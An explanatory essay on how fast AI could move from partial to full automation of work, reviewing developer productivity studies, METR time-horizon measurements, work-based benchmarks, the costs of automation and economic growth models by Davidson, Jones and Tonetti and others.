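A pull request, or proposed change to code, is only one step towards a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Its matched event study compared developers before and after they started using an AI tool with similar developers who didn't start. Tools that suggest the next few lines raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. The total gain was 140% with AI agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

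The gains were much smaller in finished software. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, AI users started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (versions ready for people to use). App stores also received more new apps, but total downloads didn't rise to match.

| Stage | Change with AI | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | up to +180% | Demirer and colleagues |
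| Pull requests per developer | +109% in total, about +46% due to AI | He and colleagues |
| Projects | +50% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Releases | +30% | Demirer and colleagues |
| App downloads | no matching rise | Demirer and colleagues |

The two studies cover different people, so the table doesn't follow the same code from one stage to the next. Demirer and colleagues' sample is much larger than a single company, but their developers also chose when to start using AI, and someone might begin using an agent just as they start an ambitious project. Releases are an imperfect measure because each one may now contain more improvements. People's limited time for apps may explain why downloads didn't rise, and it would limit the value of extra software even if firms adopted AI instantly.

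Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. Suppose output Y depends equally on AI effort A and human effort H, both of which start at 1. A standard formula with this elasticity is:

Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI effort tripled and human effort stayed the same, output would rise by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%. Output would triple only if human effort tripled as well.

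But the estimate of 0.25 describes tools that couldn't do the human part of the work well. If AI learned to choose what to build, test it properly and decide when to release it, this work would no longer depend on human effort and the limit would disappear. The 30% figure is therefore good evidence that today's AI needs people, but weak evidence about what a drop-in worker could do.

Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to enter because programmers work entirely on computers, can test much of their work automatically and can usually undo mistakes. Other industries will probably get less from the same AI systems at first.

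Even within the company that He and colleagues studied, starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. If age is the main reason, established firms will gain less from AI than new firms, and some uptake will have to wait until established firms replace their old systems or new competitors grow.

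## How much of the economy's work can AI do now?

AI systems can finish many well-defined computer tasks that would take a skilled person several days. They still fail at most of the half-day tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them, and robots do only a small part of the world's physical work. By a generous estimate, AI could do about 15% of American work, weighted by pay, without a person's help. It probably now does closer to 2%, the share of working hours that workers say it saves them.

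### The length of task AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI's abilities is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the specialists take, at which it succeeds half the time. The AI usually works several times faster than a person.

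METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t. The horizon h is the task length at which p is one half, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the AI completes 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 99% of tasks about a hundredth as long. A system with a 16-hour horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

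| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) is the source of these rounded figures, and it also notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR can locate a model's limit only if the model fails enough of the tasks in its test, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. People had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the other lengths were estimates (METR, 2026). Small choices in the analysis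 also matter more when few tasks are hard enough. METR explained in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

In November, METR released a longer and more varied test, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The Information reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times in the new test are also estimates.

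METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal steps on METR's chart also vary in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was within that range. The later rise from 40 minutes to many hours was harder to achieve.

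### Why a week-long task is not a week of someone's job

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a day of a professional's work. Its tasks suit a newcomer who knows nothing about the project, whereas an employee's work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the company. The tasks also have answers that a program can check, and success rarely depends on other people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of the original tasks penalized mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. He concludes that the results tell us almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, because a system that couldn't do these tasks would be unlikely to manage messier ones, but success on them is only weak evidence that AI could replace those workers.

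The November test included some work that a program cannot mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at them.

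In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By the formula above, with b equal to 1, a system with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 87% of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 35%. Their success rate also varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the software that runs finished models.

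In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam calculates that AI is 80% reliable only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's results gives lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that real performance is improving much more slowly than influential forecasts implied.

Tasks that nobody could complete as assigned can greatly shorten an AI's measured 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are too vague or rely on broken software, the AI must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. By the same formula, this cuts its measured 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such tasks, but the right adjustment is uncertain.

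OpenAI's progress also looks faster at lower success rates. In October, its agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at the same modest success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Some of the gain may have come from researchers learning to choose more suitable tasks.

### Tests based on paid work

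Other tests use work that people do for money. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and other professionals compared the AI's result with a person's without knowing which was which. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month later, uses 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animated videos and games. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

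A year ago, the best models equalled or beat professionals on almost half of GDPval's tasks, but the best agent completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. These figures understate what current systems can do, but they show how much results can differ between tests of the same generation of AI.

A GDPval task comes with a full brief and the necessary files, and ends with one document or a small set of them. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average and often required several kinds of software. An agent might write a good script for a product video but produce images in which the product changes shape between scenes. The client would reject the video, so the agent would get no credit for the script. AI can therefore do most parts of a project well and still complete very few projects.

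Using a computer is another bounded skill. OSWorld, a test from 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary programs, such as changing a spreadsheet, and automatically checks the results. At first, the best model completed 12% of the tasks, compared with 72% for people. By early 2026, leading models had caught up with people on a corrected version of the test.

AI models' scores on professional work are still rising. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, a test of longer projects in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI created the test and reported the scores itself, so independent results would be stronger evidence.

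### Small error rates add up

An AI must be much more reliable to complete a project with many steps than to answer a single question. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the project, its chance of completing 100 independent steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
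| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

People also make mistakes, but they notice and correct many of them. If the AI in the first row caught and fixed nine out of ten of its errors, it would do as well as the one in the second row. Leading systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

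Real errors are not independent, however. METR tested GPT-5 several times on each of a set of tasks of about two hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the AI again helps only with the last group. OpenAI reports that the newest Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 91%. But the model might instead get the same 62.5% right every time and the rest wrong every time, in which case more attempts would not help.

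Unreliable AI can still save time if a person checks its work. The software engineer Andre Infante illustrates this with a firm that translates books of 5,000 sentences. A translator takes 300 hours at $60 an hour. Checking a machine translation takes 100 hours, plus the time to redo each wrong sentence, while every error that reaches readers costs the firm $50 in lost business. Treating the machine as free and assuming that redoing a sentence takes as long as translating it from scratch gives these costs:

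| Sentences the machine gets right | Person alone | Machine, with a person checking | Machine alone | Human hours in the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18,000 | $18,600 | $175,000 | 300 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 98% | $18,000 | $6,360 | $5,000 | 0 |

The human work falls by only 21 hours as accuracy rises from 90% to 97%, and one more percentage point removes the remaining 109. If an error cost $500 instead of $50, the firm would keep its translators until the machine was nearly 99.8% accurate. Infante notes that real sentences vary in difficulty, which would make the change less abrupt. Different tasks would also reach this point at different times, so the whole economy would change more gradually than any one task.

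### How long self-driving cars took

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of AI going from demonstrations to replacing a worker. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered just over seven miles. The next year, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, and by 2010 its cars could drive demonstration routes without anyone intervening.

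Waymo took another ten years to offer the public rides with nobody at the wheel, starting in Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026, it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is about 57,000 a day, while Uber's customers make more than 30 million trips and orders a day worldwide. More than 15 years after the first successful demonstrations, driverless cars still do a tiny part of the world's driving.

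Much of the delay came from the danger of mistakes. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each death on the roads, so a few thousand miles of perfect driving is very little evidence that a car is safe. As long as someone had to stay alert behind the wheel, improvements made the car more helpful to the driver but saved no wages. A reader of Infante's essay pointed out that driverless cars can still need some labour. In 2023, each remote worker at Waymo's rival Cruise was monitoring 15 to 20 cars.

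Self-driving cars are a better guide to automating jobs such as running a power grid than to most office work, which carries less risk and should need much less testing.

### Work that AI could do but not cheaply enough

Even a reliable AI system will replace a person only where it costs less. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) tested this for computer vision, software that interprets images. They found 414 tasks in the O\*NET task descriptions that computer vision could do. They asked people who do these tasks how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building it, and compared that with the pay it would save.

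Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, in which some of the same researchers summarise the study, gives the example of a bakery. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's work. A bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, would save at most about $14,000 a year by automating these checks, much less than the system would cost. A factory with hundreds of bakers could save far more for the same cost.

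At the estimated costs, only 23% of vision work, measured by pay, was worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its own vision work. If one supplier served a whole industry at competitive prices, the share could rise to as much as 88%. Large cost reductions would also help, but each further increase in automation would require a larger reduction, because the remaining tasks employ few people or pay little.

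The 23% is probably too low for tasks that language models can do, because firms buy access to shared general models instead of each paying to train their own. They may still have to pay to connect the model to their records and to have someone check the results.

Running the models can be expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026. By comparison, a baker on $48,000 a year earns about $190 per working day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers do unusually valuable work, so this much use could make sense there long before it would in most offices. But the price of a given ability is falling quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, work that costs $2,400 today would cost about $90 in three years.

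### Physical work and robots

Much of the economy's work can't be done remotely. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. So even if AI could do everything a remote worker does, the jobs that account for more than half of all pay would still need people or robots for at least part of the work.

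These figures give a rough upper estimate of how much work today's AI could do. OpenAI's agents complete about a third of half-day research tasks. If AI could do a third of the work in every job that people can do from home, it could do about 15% of all work, measured by pay. Counting the desk work in other jobs, such as writing up a nurse's notes, would raise the figure. But most workplaces are less suited to AI than OpenAI is, and completing a third of the tasks is worth less than doing a third of the work if someone has to find out which tasks failed. The estimate also ignores whether using AI would be worth the cost.

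Robots are common only where companies can control the surroundings. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, roughly one for every 750 workers in the world. Most repeat a limited set of movements in a factory. Amazon uses about a million more robots in its warehouses. Companies are testing human-shaped robots that could use the same tools and spaces as people. A general-purpose robot would have to handle unfamiliar objects without breaking them, and developers have far fewer recordings of skilled movement to train it on than they have text to train language models.

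Manufacturers would also need time to build enough robots. About 100 million Americans have jobs that they can't do entirely from home. Factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, so making one for each of these workers would take about 185 years at that rate. If output doubled every year, it would take about seven years. Robots that worked day and night could each replace more than one person, which would shorten both times.

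### Is AI already replacing workers?

If AI could already do whole jobs, employment should be falling in the occupations most exposed to it. The clearest signs of this so far are among young workers. In their August 2026 update to a study of American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% in the first version a year earlier. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

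AI could plausibly affect beginners first, because they often do the short, well-defined tasks it does best, while experienced colleagues know more about the company and its customers. But remote work could produce the same gap even if AI had no effect. Many exposed occupations, such as programming, are also easy to do from home, and employers may have become less willing to hire beginners for them because it is harder to train someone they rarely meet. The first version of the study still found the pattern after leaving out occupations suited to remote work, which is evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation.

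Wu (September 2026) finds no spike in unemployment among graduates. Exposed occupations could still have lost jobs, because young people can find other work, as they did when telephone exchanges stopped hiring operators. Suppose a fifth of young workers would normally have exposed jobs, and 19% of those jobs disappear. About 4% of young workers would then have to look elsewhere. If three quarters of them found other jobs, unemployment among young workers would rise by only about one percentage point, which the economy's usual fluctuations could easily hide. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on workers early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but judge the overall effect on the labour market to be small and mixed.

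## What do economic models say about the time from partial to full automation?

Estimates from economic models of the time from partial to full automation range from less than a year to more than 75 years. In most of these models, the tasks that people still do limit total output until machines can do those too. The models differ in how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and especially in how much AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

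### How the remaining human tasks limit output

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that is at least 200 years old. In their model, the economy produces output by combining many tasks. People do each task until it is automated, and machines do it from then on.

The effect of automation depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If s is below 1, the scarce tasks limit output. For example, a restaurant with a machine that cooks unlimited meals can still serve only as many as its waiters can carry.

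Aghion and colleagues assume that s is below 1 for a historical reason. In an earlier model by Joseph Zeira, where s equals 1, automation should speed up growth and give the owners of machines a rising share of income. Neither happened for most of the 20th century, although automation continued. If s is below 1, automated goods become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as they did with food after farms mechanised. This can offset the rise in the share of tasks that machines do. Another possible explanation is that people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones.

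To find the most that partial automation can add to output, suppose that all tasks are equally important and that people do all of them at first. Output is

Y = (average of X^(−k))^(−1/k), with k = (1 − s)/s

where X is the amount done of each task. Workers spread evenly over the tasks supply an amount L of each one, so Y is also L. Now suppose that machines do a share b of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. For these tasks, X^(−k) is zero. The workers all move to the remaining share, 1 − b, so each of those tasks gets L/(1 − b). The average becomes (1 − b) × (L/(1 − b))^(−k), which gives

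Y = L × (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − s))

Output therefore rises by at most a factor of (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − s)). The actual gain would be smaller because real machines cost money and have limited capacity.

The choice of s makes a large difference. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3, while the best guess in Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy is equivalent to about 0.67.

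| Share of tasks automated | Most that output can rise, s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 7 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Even the smallest figures are based on the assumption that all displaced workers can do other useful work. Jones and Tonetti make a similar calculation in which displaced workers do not move to the remaining tasks. They find that machines with unlimited productivity at all cognitive tasks, which they value at a third of output, would raise output by less than a fifth. In the simple model above, automating a third of tasks with the same s of 0.3 raises output by up to 78%, because displaced workers do move. The gain in the first few years would probably be closer to the lower figure, since people need time to change occupation.

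The largest figures leave out buildings, machinery and land. Davidson's model includes physical capital, and he guesses that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise output only about sixfold if physical capital stayed the same.

### How the period would look from inside

Automating one more percentage point of tasks raises output much more near the end of the period than at the start. The next table shows the increases, using the formula with s = 0.5.

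| Tasks already automated | Rise in output from one more percentage point |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 98% | 300% |

If machines took over one percentage point of tasks each year, growth in the early decades would resemble an ordinary economic boom. Growth in the last few years before full automation would be unprecedented, even though the pace of automation had stayed the same. Slow growth is therefore weak evidence that full automation is far away, unless we also know how quickly machines are taking over tasks.

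Employment could be just as misleading. In this model, everyone keeps a job until the last task is automated, because displaced workers move to tasks that machines can't do. Their pay rises because those tasks become more valuable, while spending on the automated tasks shrinks as they get cheaper.

Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Total output grows steadily. Machine owners eventually receive about a third of all income and workers about two thirds, even though workers do a shrinking share of the tasks. If AI's contribution is measured by its share of income, the period from partial to full automation might therefore seem never to end. Baumann's 10%-to-90% measure could have this problem, while Davidson's avoids it by using 2020 values.

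*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, finds that wages can fall before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than investors add equipment for the displaced workers to use. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) If automation is slow enough, wages may keep rising.

### How Davidson estimates the length of the period

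Davidson's 2023 report estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. Davidson starts at 20% because a few isolated successes, such as driverless vehicles, could bring the share to 5%, and at 50% AI would already be transforming the economy.

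He divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do only the first 20%. Compute is the number of calculations done in training. Effective compute also counts better algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as many calculations for the same result doubles effective compute.

His best guess is that the gap is 10,000-fold, but he finds anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. The evidence is indirect:

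- OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which would be a gap of about 90,000-fold.
- People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. By extending that relationship far beyond the data, he gets a gap of about 100-fold.
- If AI needs practice at month-long tasks to do the hardest work, but only at tasks of a few seconds to do the first 20%, the gap could be more than 100,000-fold.
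- Companies often have to rearrange a job before AI can do part of it. AI good enough to make this worthwhile may already be close to doing the whole job, which points to a smaller gap.

The speed of the transition depends on how fast algorithms and chips improve and how fast spending grows. Davidson assumes that companies can achieve the first tenfold increase quickly by using a larger fraction of the world's AI chips for a single training run. The remaining thousandfold increase must come from better algorithms, cheaper computing and more chips. If these together provide a 2.5-fold increase each year, which is roughly the assumed rate, this takes seven or eight years. A more detailed simulation with some additional bottlenecks raises the total to about twelve years.

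AI then shortens the period by helping with its own development. If it does half of the tasks in AI research, researchers can concentrate on the other half. By the same reasoning as in the task model, research output rises between twofold and eightfold with Davidson's value of s. Faster research produces AI that can do more of the tasks, which speeds up research again. AI also increases economic output, some of which pays for more chips.

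| Version of Davidson's calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, people do all the research | 8 |
| Detailed simulation, people do all the research | 12 |
| Detailed simulation, AI helps | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The last figure is lower partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. For example, if AI that can do everything needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's systems, the gap from 20% to 100% can't be 10,000-fold. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

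Davidson adjusts the results for things the model leaves out. He adds some probability to a very short period, because AI might improve in a sudden jump, but otherwise makes the period about 30% longer to allow for delays in developing and deploying AI. His final estimates are a 20% chance that the period lasts less than 0.8 years, a 50% chance of less than three years, an 80% chance of less than ten, and a 10% chance of more than 20. These estimates are his judgements, informed by a model whose most important inputs are guesses.

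### Why easier AI would mean a shorter period

If training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes roughly 100,000 times less compute than Davidson's main estimate, the median time from partial to full automation falls from 2.9 years to 1.7, and 80% of the simulations complete the transition within 3.9 years instead of 7.6. The median date for full automation moves from 2043 to about 2034.

If full automation requires less training compute, the period from partial to full automation is shorter for two reasons. First, the gap in compute between the two can't be as large, because it has to fit between today's AI and AI that can do everything. Second, companies would start to cross that gap while the largest training run still used a small fraction of the world's chips, so they could increase that fraction quickly.

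But a longer period between partial and full automation can bring full automation sooner. If we hold the requirement for full automation fixed, a larger gap means that the requirement for automating 20% of tasks is lower, so AI meets it earlier. AI then has more time to speed up research and attract investment. Expecting AI to be useful long before it can do everything is therefore some reason to expect full automation earlier.

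Davidson's report also uses this mechanism to argue against a transitional period of decades. He thinks it would be hard for partly capable AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year without attracting enough investment to reach full automation within about ten years, unless that required an extreme amount of compute. This argument is much weaker for AI worth only as much as airplanes or smartphones. An industry with $1 trillion in sales can't invest nearly as much as one with $30 trillion, so the early part of the transitional period could last longer than the part Davidson studies.

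The model's result also depends on compute being enough to automate the remaining tasks. The model doesn't include the data or practice environments AI learns from. If the last tasks need years of experience inside companies, or a new kind of learning algorithm, spending more on chips may not help much.

### How the 2023 forecast has aged

Davidson assumed that algorithms would at first double in efficiency every 2.5 years. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate of a threefold improvement each year, or a doubling about every seven and a half months. Davidson noted that faster progress in algorithms would bring full automation forward by several years and shorten the time between partial and full automation.

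The investment boom may lengthen the period from partial to full automation. Davidson expected spending to rise quickly once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. This rise seems to have begun, since four companies plan to spend $725 billion in 2026. In his model, companies can increase the fraction of chips used for one training run only until they reach a limit. He thought in 2023 that this fraction could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that only 10- to 100-fold growth would still be possible by 2030. If companies reach the limit before AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, the period will begin earlier but last longer.

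It isn't clear whether Davidson's period has started. The generous estimate is that AI could now do about 15% of American work, which might be close to 20% of cognitive work, but workers' reports of the time it saves them imply a much lower share. If AI reached the 20% mark at the end of 2026, Davidson's 2023 probabilities would put the median date for full automation at the end of 2029, with a 20% chance of it coming after 2036.

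Davidson's later work looks at what happens once AI can do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that better algorithms alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress, at today's pace, in one year. This estimate is about the speed of AI progress at the end of the period, so we can't directly compare it with the earlier probabilities, which cover the whole period.

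### When a feedback loop keeps accelerating

Suppose AI does all the research on AI algorithms and the number of chips stays the same. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement may be harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty.

Davidson's 2023 report estimates that algorithmic efficiency has doubled about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, though he describes the data behind this estimate as very uncertain. If that continued with AI doing all the research, each doubling of efficiency would take about 13% less time than the one before. If each doubling of effort instead produced only 0.8 doublings of efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would take about 19% longer than the one before. Progress would speed up only if each doubling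 of effort produced more than one doubling of efficiency.

In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, the research organisation Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating AI progress, a 65% chance that better chip technology alone would, and an 80% chance that producing more chips alone would. The more likely routes require more equipment and factories, so they would probably take longer to get started.

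*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other fields leads within six years to a singularity, meaning that growth in the model accelerates without limit. A real economy would run into physical limits first, so the result is better evidence that growth would accelerate than of how far it would go.

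In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would dramatically raise the growth rate even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough by itself, since a company with brilliant AI researchers would still need workers or robots to build its factories.

### Why weak links could make the period last decades

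Jones and Tonetti give the most detailed argument that this period will be long. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and use US history to estimate how quickly automation removes them.

They find that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation came from handing more tasks to machines, because the weak links would soon have limited the gains from improving machines at the tasks they already did. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its total factor productivity growth through 2023.

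These results depend heavily on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. The answers imply that automation rose from 33% of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation actually advanced half as fast, their lower estimate of machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

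In simulations of the future, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. Machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate typical of private business in one version, and as quickly as they have in the computer industry in the other.

| | Machines improve as in all private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
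| Remaining human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Growth without limit, if machines can do every task | not within 75 years | before 2060 |

If the starting rates stayed constant, machines would take over half of today's human tasks in about 41 years at 1.7% of the remaining tasks per year, or about 17 years at 4%. The rate rises over time in both versions, so the actual times would be shorter. These figures count tasks without weighting them by pay, so they are only a rough guide to when broad automation would arrive.

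The end of the period also depends on whether some tasks always need a person. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at those tasks. If machines can do everything, growth accelerates without limit. In the slower version, these two futures look almost the same for 75 years, so we could not tell from the next few decades of data which one was coming.

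In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up greatly only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### Where the two camps disagree

Models that predict a short period also include these bottlenecks. Davidson's model has an elasticity below 1, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks quickly enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, draws the same contrast between Jones and Tonetti's work and that of Davidson's group.

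Weak links limit how much output rises when machines do a given share of tasks, but they don't by themselves limit how fast that share can rise. Jones and Tonetti find slow automation mainly because they assume machines will improve at historical rates, and even their fast version only applies the computer industry's past rate to everything else. No machine in that history could learn a new job as an employee does. If drop-in workers arrive, the share of automated tasks could rise much faster than in either version, though history is probably the better guide if they don't.

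Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this objection in reply to Jones. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation would happen earlier than Jones considers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks.

The numbers in Jones and Tonetti's paper are still changing. Growth in 2040 is almost 10% in the fast version of the model in their March 2026 draft, but Bayesian Investor quoted 13% in July. A revision of that size matters less than the choice between the fast version and the slower one, which changes the date of unlimited growth by more than 40 years.

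GATE, a model Epoch AI released in 2025, links the share of tasks that AI can do to effective compute, as Davidson's model does, but it lets investors choose how much to spend by weighing the cost today against the output they expect later. The time from partial to full automation therefore depends on assumptions about investors. Investors who foresee large gains from automation spend heavily before AI can do most tasks, which shortens this period. If real investors are more doubtful or can't borrow enough, it will last longer.

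Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simplest first. Machines eventually do all the work if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be; otherwise, some work always remains for people. Their two main scenarios for AGI assume that full automation takes 20 years in one and five in the other. Because these durations are assumptions, the model shows what could happen to wages and output during the transition but is not evidence of how long it would take.

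| Model | Assumption that matters most | Time to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues, steady-growth example | machines take over a fixed fraction of remaining tasks each year | never quite complete |
| Davidson's 2023 report | a 10,000-fold gap, which AI helps to cross | about 3 years from the 20% mark |
| GATE | investors foresee the gains from automation | depends on the inputs chosen |
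| Korinek and Suh | human work has a maximum complexity | 5 or 20 years, by assumption |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | machines improve as in all private business | more than 75 years, if ever |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | machines improve as in the computer industry | before 2060, if people aren't essential |

None of these models gives much weight to governments that decide to slow AI down. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. But it lists regulation among the things that could prevent such growth.

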